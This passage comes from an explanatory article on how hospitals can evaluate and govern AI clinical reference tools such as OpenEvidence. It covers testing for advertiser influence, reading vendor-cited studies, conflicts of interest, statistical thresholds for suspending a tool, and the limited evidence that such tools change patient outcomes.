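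A hospital should ask the vendor whether advertisers can affect the search, the ranking of sources or the wording, and whether they can choose which questions their adverts appear beside. To check the vendor's answer, staff could write questions for which two drugs are equally suitable, and count how often the tool names the advertised drug first, both before and during a campaign. With 100 questions, an increase from 50 to 62 could still be chance, so the test needs several hundred. It also needs a comparison with drugs that nobody is advertising, because a model update during the campaign could also change the answers.

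Vendors also use research in their advertising. In July, OpenEvidence announced that physicians in the NOHARM study had chosen it more often than all other external AI chatbots combined (22.3% of responses compared with 19.8%). Physicians gave 202 responses in that part of the study, so the difference is about five. These percentages measure popularity, not accuracy. In the same press release, the company warns that the NOHARM benchmarking had not been peer reviewed and should be "taken with a grain of salt".

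Researchers can have conflicts of interest too. NOHARM tested Google's models, and several of its researchers have consulted for Google. This doesn't invalidate the work, but a buyer should prefer studies whose questions and analysis are published, so that others can check them. Anyone at the hospital who holds shares in a vendor or takes money from one should declare it and take no part in the marking.

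### When to withdraw a tool

A hospital should decide before launch what would make it switch the tool off. Suppose it accepts a serious error rate of 0.5%. In a monthly sample of 50 answers, a tool with exactly that rate would produce two or more serious errors only about 3% of the time, so finding two is a reasonable trigger for suspension. Over a year of monthly checks, though, the same tool would have about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm, so the first response should be to suspend it briefly and review more answers.

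Some problems justify suspension without any statistics:

- The tool repeats a serious error after the vendor claims to have fixed it.
- The vendor changes the model without the notice that the contract requires.
- Advertisers turn out to have influenced the content of answers.
- The vendor refuses to provide the records needed to investigate harm to a patient.

The hospital can often withdraw only part of a tool. If the errors concern children's doses, for example, it can block questions about them and leave the rest available. It also needs a replacement ready, because a vendor may end access, as OpenEvidence did in the UK and EU.

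### Effects on patients

No published trial seems to show that OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI improves or worsens patients' health. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve outcomes. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about research on AI and clinical reasoning, most of which relies on simulated cases.

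The closest evidence is the Kenyan trial described earlier, which found no significant difference in treatment failures. The tool in that trial reviewed clinicians' notes, so the result may not apply to a tool that answers questions about the literature.

Vendors that claim their AI tools improve care should have to show it. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a centre for education and research, told Spichak that nobody necessarily expects reference material to affect outcomes. This is partly fair, since hospitals never demanded randomised trials of textbooks. But no editor checks these tools' answers before clinicians read them, and vendors advertise the tools as a way to make better decisions.

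Showing that a tool improves patient outcomes would take a large study. If treatment fails in 2% of patients, a trial would need about 35,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%, and more if it randomised whole clinics. The Kenyan trial was less than a third of that size. A single hospital can't run a trial on that scale, but a group of hospitals that plans to introduce a tool anyway could give departments access in a random order. The hospitals could then compare prescribing errors, emergency readmissions and deaths between departments that have the tool and those still waiting for it.
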